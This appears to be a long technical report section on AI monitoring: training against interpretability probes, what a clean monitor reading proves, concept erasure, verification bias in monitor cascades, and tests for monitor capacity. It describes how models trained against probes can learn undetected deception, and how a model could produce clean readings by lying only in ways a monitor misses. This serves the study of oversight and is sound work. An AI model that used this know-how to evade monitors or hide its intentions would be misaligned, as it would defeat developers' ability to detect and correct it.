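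In the first row, the held-out probes reach 0.866 on the changed model, while the retrained probes reach only 0.770. Both sets of probes are linear, so a lack of capacity would have limited the held-out probes too. The retrained probes' shortfall must therefore come from estimation error or chance.

They also tried passing gradients through frozen probes while training the model to imitate toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and training with the probe penalty still raised it to 35%. Probes retrained after the penalized training had AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as after ordinary training.

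In a more realistic coding task, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training against a deception probe could produce either honest models or undetected deception. It also found that activations drifted enough that the probe stopped working, with or without a penalty. If a probe stops working after training, a developer therefore needs a matching run without the penalty to tell whether the penalty was the cause.

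### Should developers train on internal signals at all?

The main objection to training against a probe is that developers need some evidence about a model that training hasn't affected. Steven Byrnes quotes two versions of this objection in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and use interpretability tools only to check the result. If they also train on those tools, a good reading afterwards could mean that the model has improved or that the tool has stopped working.

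Byrnes thinks this is right for straightforward training of language models, but defends a conditional exception based on the human brain. He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. A reward that depends on a belief, such as the belief that a friend is suffering, can then change what a person wants without directly changing that belief. Removing the second term from Fel and colleagues' gradient has a similar purpose, but the separation is much weaker in a language model because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the activations. Byrnes also corrected his own argument to say that if the system happens on a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will still reinforce it. This seems to have happened in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs.

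The best argument for training against a probe is that some requirements are about how a model reaches its answer, and its output can't show whether it meets them. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. Training on outputs alone also has a version of the same problem, because it rewards whatever looks good to the judge. Supporters add that interpretability includes many tools, and that damage to one linear probe may leave the others intact.

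Libon and colleagues' results are evidence against a complete ban, as they argue, because fresh probes kept working after training that improved behaviour. But those runs lasted at most 50 steps. Repeatedly refitting the probe also puts pressure on every linear probe that could read the concept, while freezing it puts pressure on only one. When Libon and colleagues refitted the probe from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to read, which hints at this effect. Using a frozen monitor only as a reward may avoid that pressure. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results over 720 steps are encouraging, but they cover one model and one kind of misbehaviour.

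The disagreement matters most for behaviour that nobody can measure from outside the model. In all these experiments, the researchers could judge harm, lies or toxicity from the text, so they could tell whether training had worked and could label examples for new probes. A developer worried about a model that hides its intentions might have no such measure and no reliable labels. The probe could then be the main evidence, and training the model against it would make that evidence harder to trust.

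## What a clean monitor reading proves

A clean reading is a monitor output that indicates little or none of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. It proves only that the function the monitor computes with its trained parameters gave low scores. It does not prove that the behaviour is absent, which is what developers would like to know.

A detection is easier to interpret than a clean reading. If a probe separates lies from honest answers on new examples, its inputs for the two must differ, because the probe is a function that detects the difference. If the probe scores at chance, that could mean its inputs contain no difference, that only a richer class of functions can detect it, or that the same class could detect it with other parameters. The score alone can't distinguish these cases.

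### Distance relative to a class

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, give a definition that makes this precise. In a GAN, a generator network learns to produce realistic images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training stops when the discriminator can do no better than guess, which is a clean reading. Let F be a class of functions with outputs between 0 and 1. The distance between two distributions μ and ν relative to F is

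d_F(μ, ν) = the largest value, over all D in F, of |average of D under μ − average of D under ν|

In the worked example, μ stands for the lies and ν for the honest cases, and all four combinations of belief b and assertion a are equally likely.

| Class F | A best function in F | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of b and a, scaled to stay between 0 and 1 | Any constant | 0 |
| Linear thresholds on b and a | Flag when b − a is greater than 1 | 0.5 |
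| All functions of b and a | Flag when b × a is −1 | 1 |

The data are the same in every row. If F contains every function, a distance of zero means that the two distributions are identical, but it can mean very little if F is small.

Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with p parameters can give a clean reading even when the generator only repeats a fixed set of samples, such as images, from a distribution with endless variety. In their setup, the generator produces only items from a list of samples drawn from the real distribution. If the list has about p/ε² items, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability no setting of the discriminator's parameters gives a distance above ε between the generator's output and the real distribution.

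A counting argument gives the idea of the proof. A probe with 4,097 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can compute at most 2^65,552 different functions. For any one of them, the chance that its average over m random samples differs from the true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Multiplying this by the number of functions bounds the chance that any of them is off by more than ε. With ε = 0.05, about 9.1 million samples bring this bound below 1%. Doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the number of samples needed for this bound, and halving ε quadruples it.

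Arora and colleagues point out that giving the discriminator more examples of the real distribution doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit. But a class of discriminators with unlimited capacity will always find a difference between a distribution and a sample from it, because it includes functions that can memorise the sample. The same paper shows that under two standard distances based on much richer classes, a high-dimensional bell curve looks far from a sample drawn from it, even when the sample is quite large. A small class therefore gives readings that generalise to new data but rule out fewer differences.

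The theorem shows that a generator with very limited variety can satisfy a discriminator, but not that training produces such a generator. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested real GANs for this problem with a method based on the birthday paradox. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of roughly √N will often contain a duplicate. They generated batches of images, used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye.

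For two GANs trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. This suggests at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 images in the training set. A third design needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. The duplicated faces weren't copies of training images, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. The estimate can be too low if the generator produces a few images very often, but such a generator would also lack variety.

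Arora and Zhang then varied the size of the discriminator over a roughly 64-fold range while keeping the other settings fixed. The variety of the generator's output grew almost linearly with discriminator size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, and it covers only one design and one dataset, but the result is what we would expect from the theorem if training does exploit the discriminator's limits.

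The birthday test works because it compares images with each other. The kind of discriminator in the theorem scores one image at a time, and each duplicate can look realistic on its own. Some language-model failures are also visible only when outputs are compared. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line, but no single story was evidence of the problem.

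### A clean adversary and a new classifier

A clean monitor reading can be much weaker evidence in practice than in the GAN theorem, because it covers only the function that training happened to find, not every function in the class.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They wanted the networks' internal vectors to carry no information about the author's race, gender or age. (The race labels were themselves predictions from the author's location and wording.) They paired each network with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the attribute from those vectors, and trained the first network to make the adversary fail.

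The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance on this balanced data, and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its vectors. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy and the new classifier with 56.0%, although both had the same architecture, training data and test data. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

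| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Measured as accuracy above 50%, between 41% and 84% of the original signal survived.

Limited capacity can't explain why the adversary missed what the new classifier detected, because both came from the same hypothesis class. More likely, the adversary was always adjusting to a network that kept changing to evade it. The network only had to defeat the adversary's current parameters, much as a model can change until a frozen probe no longer reads it correctly.

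Enlarging the adversary didn't reliably help either. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000. The largest version reduced the leak of gender from 8.5 points above chance to 5.4, but none of the larger versions reduced the leak of race in the sentiment task. When they made sentiment and race correlated in the training data, the new classifier's accuracy on race rose from 60.6% with the standard adversary to 68.7% with the largest one. Using five adversaries at once worked better in most of the tests, but with ten, the model could no longer learn the main task.

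They conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted", and that developers should check it with a classifier trained afterwards, preferably on unseen data. The same advice applies to any monitor that has influenced training. If a new classifier scored no better than chance, that would be better evidence than the adversary doing so, but it would still only show that classifiers of that kind fail.

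### Erasing a concept from one class of probe

Work on concept erasure, which edits a model's activations to remove a concept, gives the clearest examples of protection that covers only one class of predictors. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method Fel and colleagues applied to an image model, proves that no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept.

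One direction of the proof is short. With a linear predictor and a convex penalty, replacing every example with its class average cannot raise the average penalty. If the class averages are equal, every example becomes the same point, so a linear predictor gives them all the same output.

LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
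2. Remove the directions that correlate with the concept. A concept with two values needs only one.
3. Undo the rescaling.

This edit changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other edit of the form Px + b that makes the averages equal. On short biographies processed by the language model BERT, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

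In the lie example, the lies and the honest cases both average (0, 0). LEACE would leave the data unchanged because the theorem's condition already holds, even though the product of b and a identifies every lie. The theorem's guarantee against linear classifiers also covers only convex penalties. Counting mistakes isn't a convex penalty, so a hard linear threshold can still get three of the four cases right.

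The protection also doesn't cover everything a linear layer can do. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the output of a two-class linear classifier can't reveal a concept protected this way. But the paper also constructs a classifier with more classes whose output reveals the concept completely. In the lie example, a linear classifier with four outputs can identify the combination of belief and assertion, which reveals whether the model lied. The last layer of a language model is a linear classifier with thousands of outputs, one for each token, so in principle its output could depend on a concept that a linear probe can't detect.

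An obvious response is to erase the concept so that a richer class of classifiers can't detect it. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* using kernels, similarity functions that let a linear method work as if its input included many non-linear features. They erased gender from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers could predict gender with over 99% accuracy using any of the kernels tested. After erasure, a classifier using the same kernel and settings as the erasure averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel.

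Other classifiers recovered the concept easily. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings was 98% accurate. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues had used for the erasure. A classifier using a sigmoid kernel scored 49% in every case. A team that used only that classifier as its monitor would have had a clean reading every time, even though the neural network could still recover the concept.

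### Erasure against every reader

More recent methods are meant to protect against non-linear classifiers in general. Saillenfest and Lemberger (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025) projected the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the whole distribution, not just the average, would look the same for each value of the concept. They then tested the result with new neural-network classifiers.

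| Data and concept | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after | Chance | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, gender | 100.0% | 51.8% | 50% | Correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64 |
| Biographies, gender | 99.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% | Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 54.1% |
| Tweets, race | 88.0% | 57.2% | 50% | Accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2% |

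These results are far better than those from kernel erasure, though getting them on the biographies meant losing a great deal of useful information. They still depend on the classifiers in the test, since a score of 51.8% from one kind of neural network doesn't rule out a higher score from another.

Zero mutual information between the edited vectors and the concept is the only condition that guarantees no classifier can detect the concept in those vectors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a limit on how much other information can survive under that condition. If the original vectors form a finite set and each belongs to exactly one value of the concept, the surviving information is at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about the original vector X that remains once the concept A is known.

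Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely words, half of them male and half female. Identifying a word takes 10 bits, of which gender is 1, so at most 9 bits can remain after gender is fully erased. Pairing each male word with a female one and reporting only the pair reaches this limit. Perfect erasure can therefore remove as little as 1 bit, but this method requires knowing the whole distribution, which nobody does for real activations.

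In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to learn something similar from data. An encoder turns each vector into an erased version, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the erased version and the concept's value. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is independent of the concept, then no function of the erased version can recover the concept and nothing else has been lost. The proof assumes that the rest of the original content is independent of the concept. They acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect rebuilding or independence, so they also check the result with non-linear probes, but those checks only cover the class of probes used.

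*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against every non-linear reader without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. A monitor without the key would then give a clean reading because it could not feasibly decrypt the concept, while a reader with the key could recover it easily.

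### Readings that are clean by construction

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe a check that can't fail. A team applies LEACE to a dataset, trains a linear probe on the same data, and reports that the probe's AUROC is 0.5. But LEACE makes the class averages equal on that data, so the best logistic probe has to output a constant, and its AUROC will be 0.5 whether or not the erasure works on new data. Testing the probe on new examples is informative, but only about that probe.

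They also found a leak despite a clean reading. A hospital might want to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. In their dataset of 19,237 images, about 88% of those with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of the rest. Someone who knew only whether each patient had a collapsed lung could therefore guess who had a tube with an AUROC of about 0.89.

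After LEACE, classifiers that read the vectors did worse than this, but among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube. The vectors therefore still added information to the diagnosis, despite the poor overall result. He and colleagues prove that linear erasure can't avoid this conflict when the diagnosis and the tube are associated and the vectors keep a linear signal of the diagnosis. In that case, if the average vectors for patients with and without the tube are equal across all patients, they must differ within at least one diagnosis group.

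Even zero mutual information protects only against a reader who has no other relevant information. He and colleagues give an example that works like the lie detector. Let w and z be independent fair coin tosses, coded +1 and −1, and release only their product. The product alone carries no information about z, so no function of it can predict z better than chance, but anyone who also knows w can recover z exactly. A filter that reads only a model's replies is like a reader who sees only the product whenever the meaning of those replies depends on the question.

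### Review that covers only flagged cases

In the cases so far, the monitor's reading was accurate and the mistake was concluding too much from it. The reading can also be wrong because of how a team reviews its monitors.

Suppose 1,000 harmful exchanges pass through a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute decides what a second stage examines. The first stage flags 700 of them. Human reviewers label everything the first stage flagged and find that the second stage caught 686 of the 700. The team reports a recall of 686/700, or 98%, but the true recall is 686/1,000, or 68.6%.

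The reported figure is the second stage's recall on the cases it received. If the first stage flagged only 350 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 98% of those, the reported figure would be 98%, but the true recall would be 34.3%. The reported figure could even rise as the first stage gets worse, if the cases it still flags are the obvious ones.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. If only patients who screen positive get a biopsy, nobody finds the cancers that the test missed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983, which requires biopsies for at least some of the patients who tested negative.

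Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described a related difficulty, the selective labels problem, in 2017. A court learns whether a defendant would have skipped trial only if a judge grants bail, so past decisions determine which outcomes are in the data. Judges may also act on things the data don't record, which makes the gap hard to correct. Developers can correct it more easily because the first stage's decision depends on a score they can log, and they can review an unflagged exchange if they have kept it and have permission to read it.

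Retraining on flagged cases alone makes the problem worse. Suppose the 700 exchanges the first stage caught are all type A and the 300 it missed are all type B. If the team discards unflagged traffic, the new training set contains no examples of type B, so it can't correct the error. If the team counts unflagged traffic as harmless, 300 harmful exchanges enter the training set labeled as harmless.

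A larger component can then miss more type B exchanges than a small one. A small one may flag some of them by accident because it can't separate them precisely from type A. A larger one can learn the distinction and reliably pass type B, in line with its training labels. If attackers notice what gets through and type B grows from 300 exchanges to 1,000, true recall falls to 686/1,700, or about 40%. Measured recall stays at 98% because the test set also comes from flagged traffic.

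The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged traffic, though the sample has to be large when harms are rare. If the 1,000 harmful exchanges are among 100,000 in total and the first stage flags 5,000, a random sample of 2,000 from the remaining 95,000 would contain about six harmful exchanges. Finding six would put the number missed at about 285 and recall at about 70%, but the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from roughly 52% to 85%.

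Even if the team found no harmful exchanges in the sample, the monitor could still have missed about 142, which would put its recall at 81%. To support a claim of 95% recall, the team would need to review about 12,900 unflagged exchanges and find no harmful ones. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold requires fewer reviews if the misses are near it, but a too-simple component may give very low scores to the cases it misses. The reviewers also have to recognise the harm, or they will miss the same cases.

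### When a clean reading is good evidence

In some settings, a reading relative to a class is enough. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that, under their assumptions, linear protection is sufficient when a vector is used only as input to a linear classifier with two outputs. Similarly, Arora and colleagues argue that if human vision is comparable to a neural network of moderate size, images that such networks classify as real should look realistic to people, even if the generator hasn't learned the true distribution.

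A linear probe on a language model is a much weaker case, because the model's later layers can compute far more than a weighted sum. Still, models do rely on some concepts in linear form. *LEACE* reports that erasing linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For a concept like this, a clean reading from a well-trained linear probe would be fairly strong evidence that the model isn't using the concept in the usual way. The evidence would be weaker if training had pushed the model to hide the concept.

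For most monitors, the value of a clean reading depends on how often the monitor catches the behaviour when it is present. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is pursuing a hidden goal in a given session, and the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of ordinary sessions.

| Recall on this kind of behaviour | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean reading |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
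| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% (no better than chance) | 10% |

The recall in the first column has to be measured on cases like the one in question. A developer can plant known examples in the current model's traffic and count how many the monitor catches, which is better than using a figure from an older model or from flagged traffic. If the monitor has influenced training, a new one fitted afterwards should get the same test. A clean reading is evidence against a wider range of signals when a richer class of probe also scores at chance on new data and the same procedure finds planted signals of similar strength. For behaviour that nobody knows how to produce on purpose, both the recall and the figure in the second column are guesses.

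Repeating the reading helps only if the monitor's misses are independent. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each lie, ten lies in a row will all escape it about one time in a thousand. But if it always catches half the kinds of lie and never catches the rest, a model that tells only the kinds it misses will produce a clean reading every time, however many times the reading is repeated.

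## How to tell whether capacity is the problem

Seven checks, done in order, can usually show whether a component's mistakes come from its hypothesis class, its training data or its input, which you can't tell from the error rate alone.

Suppose a team uses a linear probe to flag sessions where a coding agent hides a failed test. Half of the team's labelled sessions are positive, and the probe misclassifies 18.5% of new sessions.

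### 1. Estimate the best achievable error

No component can reach a measured error of zero if some of the labels are wrong. The team can roughly estimate how many are wrong from how often reviewers disagree. If two reviewers independently mislabel a share e of cases, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. In the example, the reviewers disagree on 7.7% of sessions, so e is about 4%. Even a perfect component would appear to get about 4% wrong when the team scores it against one reviewer's labels.

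This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. It is also too low for the component if the reviewers see evidence the component doesn't have, so both should work from the same text. A much stronger language model can also judge that text. If it does well, the text must contain enough evidence.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an exact version for monitors. It uses the total variation distance, TV, between the inputs from violations and those from clean cases. TV is 0 if the two kinds of input look identical and 1 if some function can always tell them apart. Let TV_H be the largest distance that functions in a class H can detect, and BA a monitor's balanced accuracy. Then

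1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

The first bracket is the error that no monitor can avoid. The middle term is the extra error from limiting the monitor to this class, and the last bracket is the signal that a monitor in the class could use but this one doesn't.

In Xu's main experiment, an assistant states a customer's personal detail, and the monitor has to judge whether the detail belongs to someone else. When leaked and correct details came from the same pool, TV was 0 and nine language models scored at chance, the best possible result. When every leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, TV was 1. A 20-line program was then always right, but the models averaged only 60.9%, and the more capable ones were not detectably more accurate. In a further test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%,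 so a larger monitor would have been the wrong fix here.

People should check a sample of the judge's labels even when the judge is a strong model. Two frontier models approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of Xu's benchmark, but simple counting revealed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this bias invalidated three of the study's findings. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also warns that grading the same cases repeatedly doesn't measure all of a judge's errors.

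### 2. Add data without changing the class

Next, the team trains the same probe on larger and larger samples and measures its error on a fixed set of held-out sessions. If the error is still falling at the largest sample, more data will help. If it has levelled off well above the best achievable error, more data of the same kind won't help much, and approximation error is a likely cause.

Training error also helps distinguish a class that is too small from a shortage of data. If the class is too small, training error rises as examples are added until it meets the held-out error, whereas with too little data it stays far below the held-out error. In Lee and Kondor's tests with alternating patterns around a circle, polynomial probes one degree too low couldn't even fit their training points. Training error isn't very informative, though, until the examples greatly outnumber the probe's inputs.

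The team should also retune the penalty on large weights at each sample size. A penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting on 1,000 examples can make the probe underfit on 64,000, which produces a plateau that the probe's class didn't cause.

### 3. Try richer classes

A plateau can also come from missing input or poor training, so the team now repeats the experiment with richer classes. The table gives invented error rates on held-out sessions.

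| Component | 1,000 examples | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | Projected plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 22% | 20% | 19% | 18.5% | 18% |
| Probe with a few products | 24% | 16% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Small neural network | 30% | 18% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 21% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Each time the sample quadruples, error falls by half as much as the time before. The linear probe's error falls by 2 points, then 1, then 0.5, so unlimited data would lower it by only another 0.5 points, to 18%. At 64,000 examples, its error is 18.5%, with 4 points from wrong labels, 14 from the limits of the class and 0.5 from limited data. The probe with products has 10% error, with 4 points from wrong labels, 4 from the limits of its class and 2 from limited data. Adding a few products therefore removes most of the linear probe's capacity mismatch.

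At 1,000 examples, the linear probe beats both richer probes. A team that compared them only at that size would conclude that extra capacity was useless.

Error rates don't reflect how confident a component is, so the team should also estimate usable information, in bits, from the held-out sessions. Suppose for simplicity that each component is equally confident in all its answers and that its confidence matches its accuracy. At 64,000 examples, the linear probe extracts 0.31 bits per session, the probe with products 0.53, the network 0.56 and the fine-tuned model 0.63. With 4% of labels wrong, the maximum is 0.76. Adding products gains 0.22 bits, and each later step gains less than 0.1.

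Xu and colleagues, who introduced usable information, prove that adding functions to a class can't raise the lowest penalty the class can reach. If the larger class does worse on held-out data, training must have failed to find its best function. Their bound on the error in estimating usable information grows with the class's ability to fit random labels, and halving that bound typically takes four times as much data.

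A richer class of classifiers can improve results and still be too simple for the concept. In a harder version of Lee and Kondor's grammatical agreement task, the correct label also flips with the verb's tense, which makes it a product of three features. On the largest model tested, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.614, and a classifier with a single product reached 0.803 even though it can't multiply three features together.

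If every model class levels off at the same error, the problem is probably in the data or the input. Large and small guards had similar results on AgentHazard, which suggests this kind of problem. If only the fine-tuned model improves, the activations may not hold the concept in a form that any small probe can read. A different layer or pooling rule is then worth trying before a bigger probe.

### 4. Check for memorisation with random labels

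A richer probe may do better because it reads the concept from the activations, or because it memorises which kinds of example had which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure a probe's ability to memorise. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using activations from the language model ELMo. The control task gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word.

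They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its advantage isn't evidence that the linear probe was too simple. Shrinking the larger network's hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective and barely reduced its performance on the real task. Dropout, a common training method that randomly disables parts of a network, didn't reliably help.

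The team in the example could give each coding project a random label that all its sessions share, and then test each probe on new sessions from the same projects. A high score would show that the probe can recognise projects, but not that it relies on them for the real task.

A control that keeps more of the real data's structure can come closer to answering that question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate internal states that lead to success from those that don't. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved every position's success rate. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.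 The team could likewise shuffle labels within each project.

Testing with random labels and testing with richer probes work best together. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline, so memorisation didn't explain the high scores on the real labels. A linear probe did poorly on one property, scoring 0.560 at one layer. A network with one hidden layer scored 0.525 on the same property, so the linear probe's low score was unlikely to come from its linearity.

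*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that control tasks are quite unlike real language tasks, because the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. So a low control score may mean only that words are hard to identify from the activations, even if the probe has plenty of capacity.

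Description length avoids some of these problems by measuring how much effort a probe needs to learn a task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length in bits is

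L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) over all later labels

A probe that learns a task from few examples compresses most of the labels well, so its code is short. The code length can be calculated from the same training runs as the learning curve in step 2. In the example, the first 1,000 labels take 1 bit each, the probe trained on them compresses the next 3,000, and so on up to 64,000. Under the earlier assumption about confidence, the total code length is about 45,600 bits for the linear probe, 36,400 for the probe with products and 37,200 for the network. The network ends with a lower error rate than the probe with products, but its code is longer because it learns more slowly.

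Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's task with a two-layer network. Using ELMo's word embeddings, which ignore the surrounding sentence, the network correctly predicted 93.7% of the parts of speech and 96.3% of the random tags. Judged by accuracy alone, the embeddings would seem to represent random tags better. But the code was shorter for the parts of speech, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Across ten probe settings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by code length was always correct.

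Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, got a similar contrast by limiting how many dimensions of the activations a network could use. On ELMo's first layer, 5 dimensions were enough for near-best accuracy on parts of speech, while the random tags needed 256. The exception was a control task with only three possible labels, which needed 17 dimensions, compared with 13 for the real task. They suspect this control was too easy.

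A text filter has to learn a concept from the training data, so doing this isn't in itself a fault in a monitor. Memorisation is a problem because it stops working on new topics.

### 5. Repeat the tests on shifted data

The team therefore tests its components on sessions from projects and an agent that were absent from training. Suppose the linear probe now gets 20% wrong, the probe with products 12%, the network 21% and the fine-tuned model 10%. The network no longer beats the linear probe, so the network had probably memorised features of the old projects. The probe with products has kept nearly all of its advantage, which greatly strengthens the case for a real capacity mismatch.

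If every component gets worse, the team should refit each class on examples from the old and new sources together, because a class may fit each source separately but not both at once. In the lie example, separate linear probes for believed and disbelieved statements are each perfect, but no single linear probe can handle both kinds. If separate linear probes work on each source and a joint one fails, the class is too small for the full range of inputs. If the joint probe works, as it did in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the original problem was in the data.

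### 6. Train an auditor to predict the errors

An auditor is a second model that looks for patterns in a component's mistakes. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) trains an auditor on a small labelled sample to predict the difference between the component's output and the true label. The component passes if the auditor's predictions are almost uncorrelated with the real errors on new data. The paper uses simple models as auditors, including ridge regression (a form of linear regression) and decision trees.

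This is closely related to multicalibration, which requires a component's probabilities to be accurate on average within every group that a given class of auditors can identify. Let f(x) be the component's probability and y the label, 0 or 1. Each auditor c looks at the input and at f(x), and outputs a number between −1 and 1. In the version that Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use, the component is multicalibrated to within γ if every auditor in the class satisfies

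|average of c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))| ≤ γ

Suppose an auditor finds an average of g, and the team adds g × c to the component's output. The average squared error changes by −2g² plus g² times the average of c². Since c² is at most 1, the average squared error falls by at least g².

One example is the lie detector that ignores belief and outputs 0.9 for denials and 0.1 for affirmations. If the auditor outputs a weighted sum of belief b and assertion a, the average product of its output and the detector's error is exactly 0, so the detector passes. If the auditor outputs −b × a instead, the average is 0.18. Adding 0.18 times this auditor's output to the detector's output cuts the average squared error from 0.09 to at most 0.058.

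If an auditor finds errors, a larger class containing the component and the auditor combined would do better. But the component's own class may not have reached its limit, because the component may just be badly trained. Błasiok and colleagues show that this is often the right explanation for neural networks. They prove that, for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, a network with n nodes that has nearly the lowest squared error possible for its size passes every auditor with k nodes at a tolerance of about √α. This is because the lowest possible error can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling by more than α each time the network grows by about k nodes. Linear probes don't have this guarantee, and the best logistic probe may not even be calibrated overall.

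Passing an audit rules out only the errors that functions in the auditor's class can detect. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, proves that achieving it for a class is about as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a function that does slightly better than chance whenever the class contains one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that even checking a similar condition on false-positive rates is computationally hard when there are too many groups to list. An auditor with a rich class can also find patterns in noise, so its findings need testing on fresh labels.

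*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested auditors for three guard models on 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. Each auditor saw the text and the guard's verdict and predicted whether the verdict was correct. On average, the three guards were right 58% to 69% of the time. The best auditor for all three, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, was right 79% to 84% of the time. Because a guard has only two possible verdicts, reversing the ones the auditor judges wrong would make the guard as accurate as the auditor.

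The text must therefore have contained evidence that the guards weren't using. This result doesn't show whether the guards lacked capacity or suitable training, since GPT-5.4 differs from them in both. The gains were uneven. The auditor with the highest average for Qwen3Guard improved on the guard in only 6 of the 13 datasets, and some fine-tuned auditors did slightly worse than trusting the guard. Some failures were common to several auditors.

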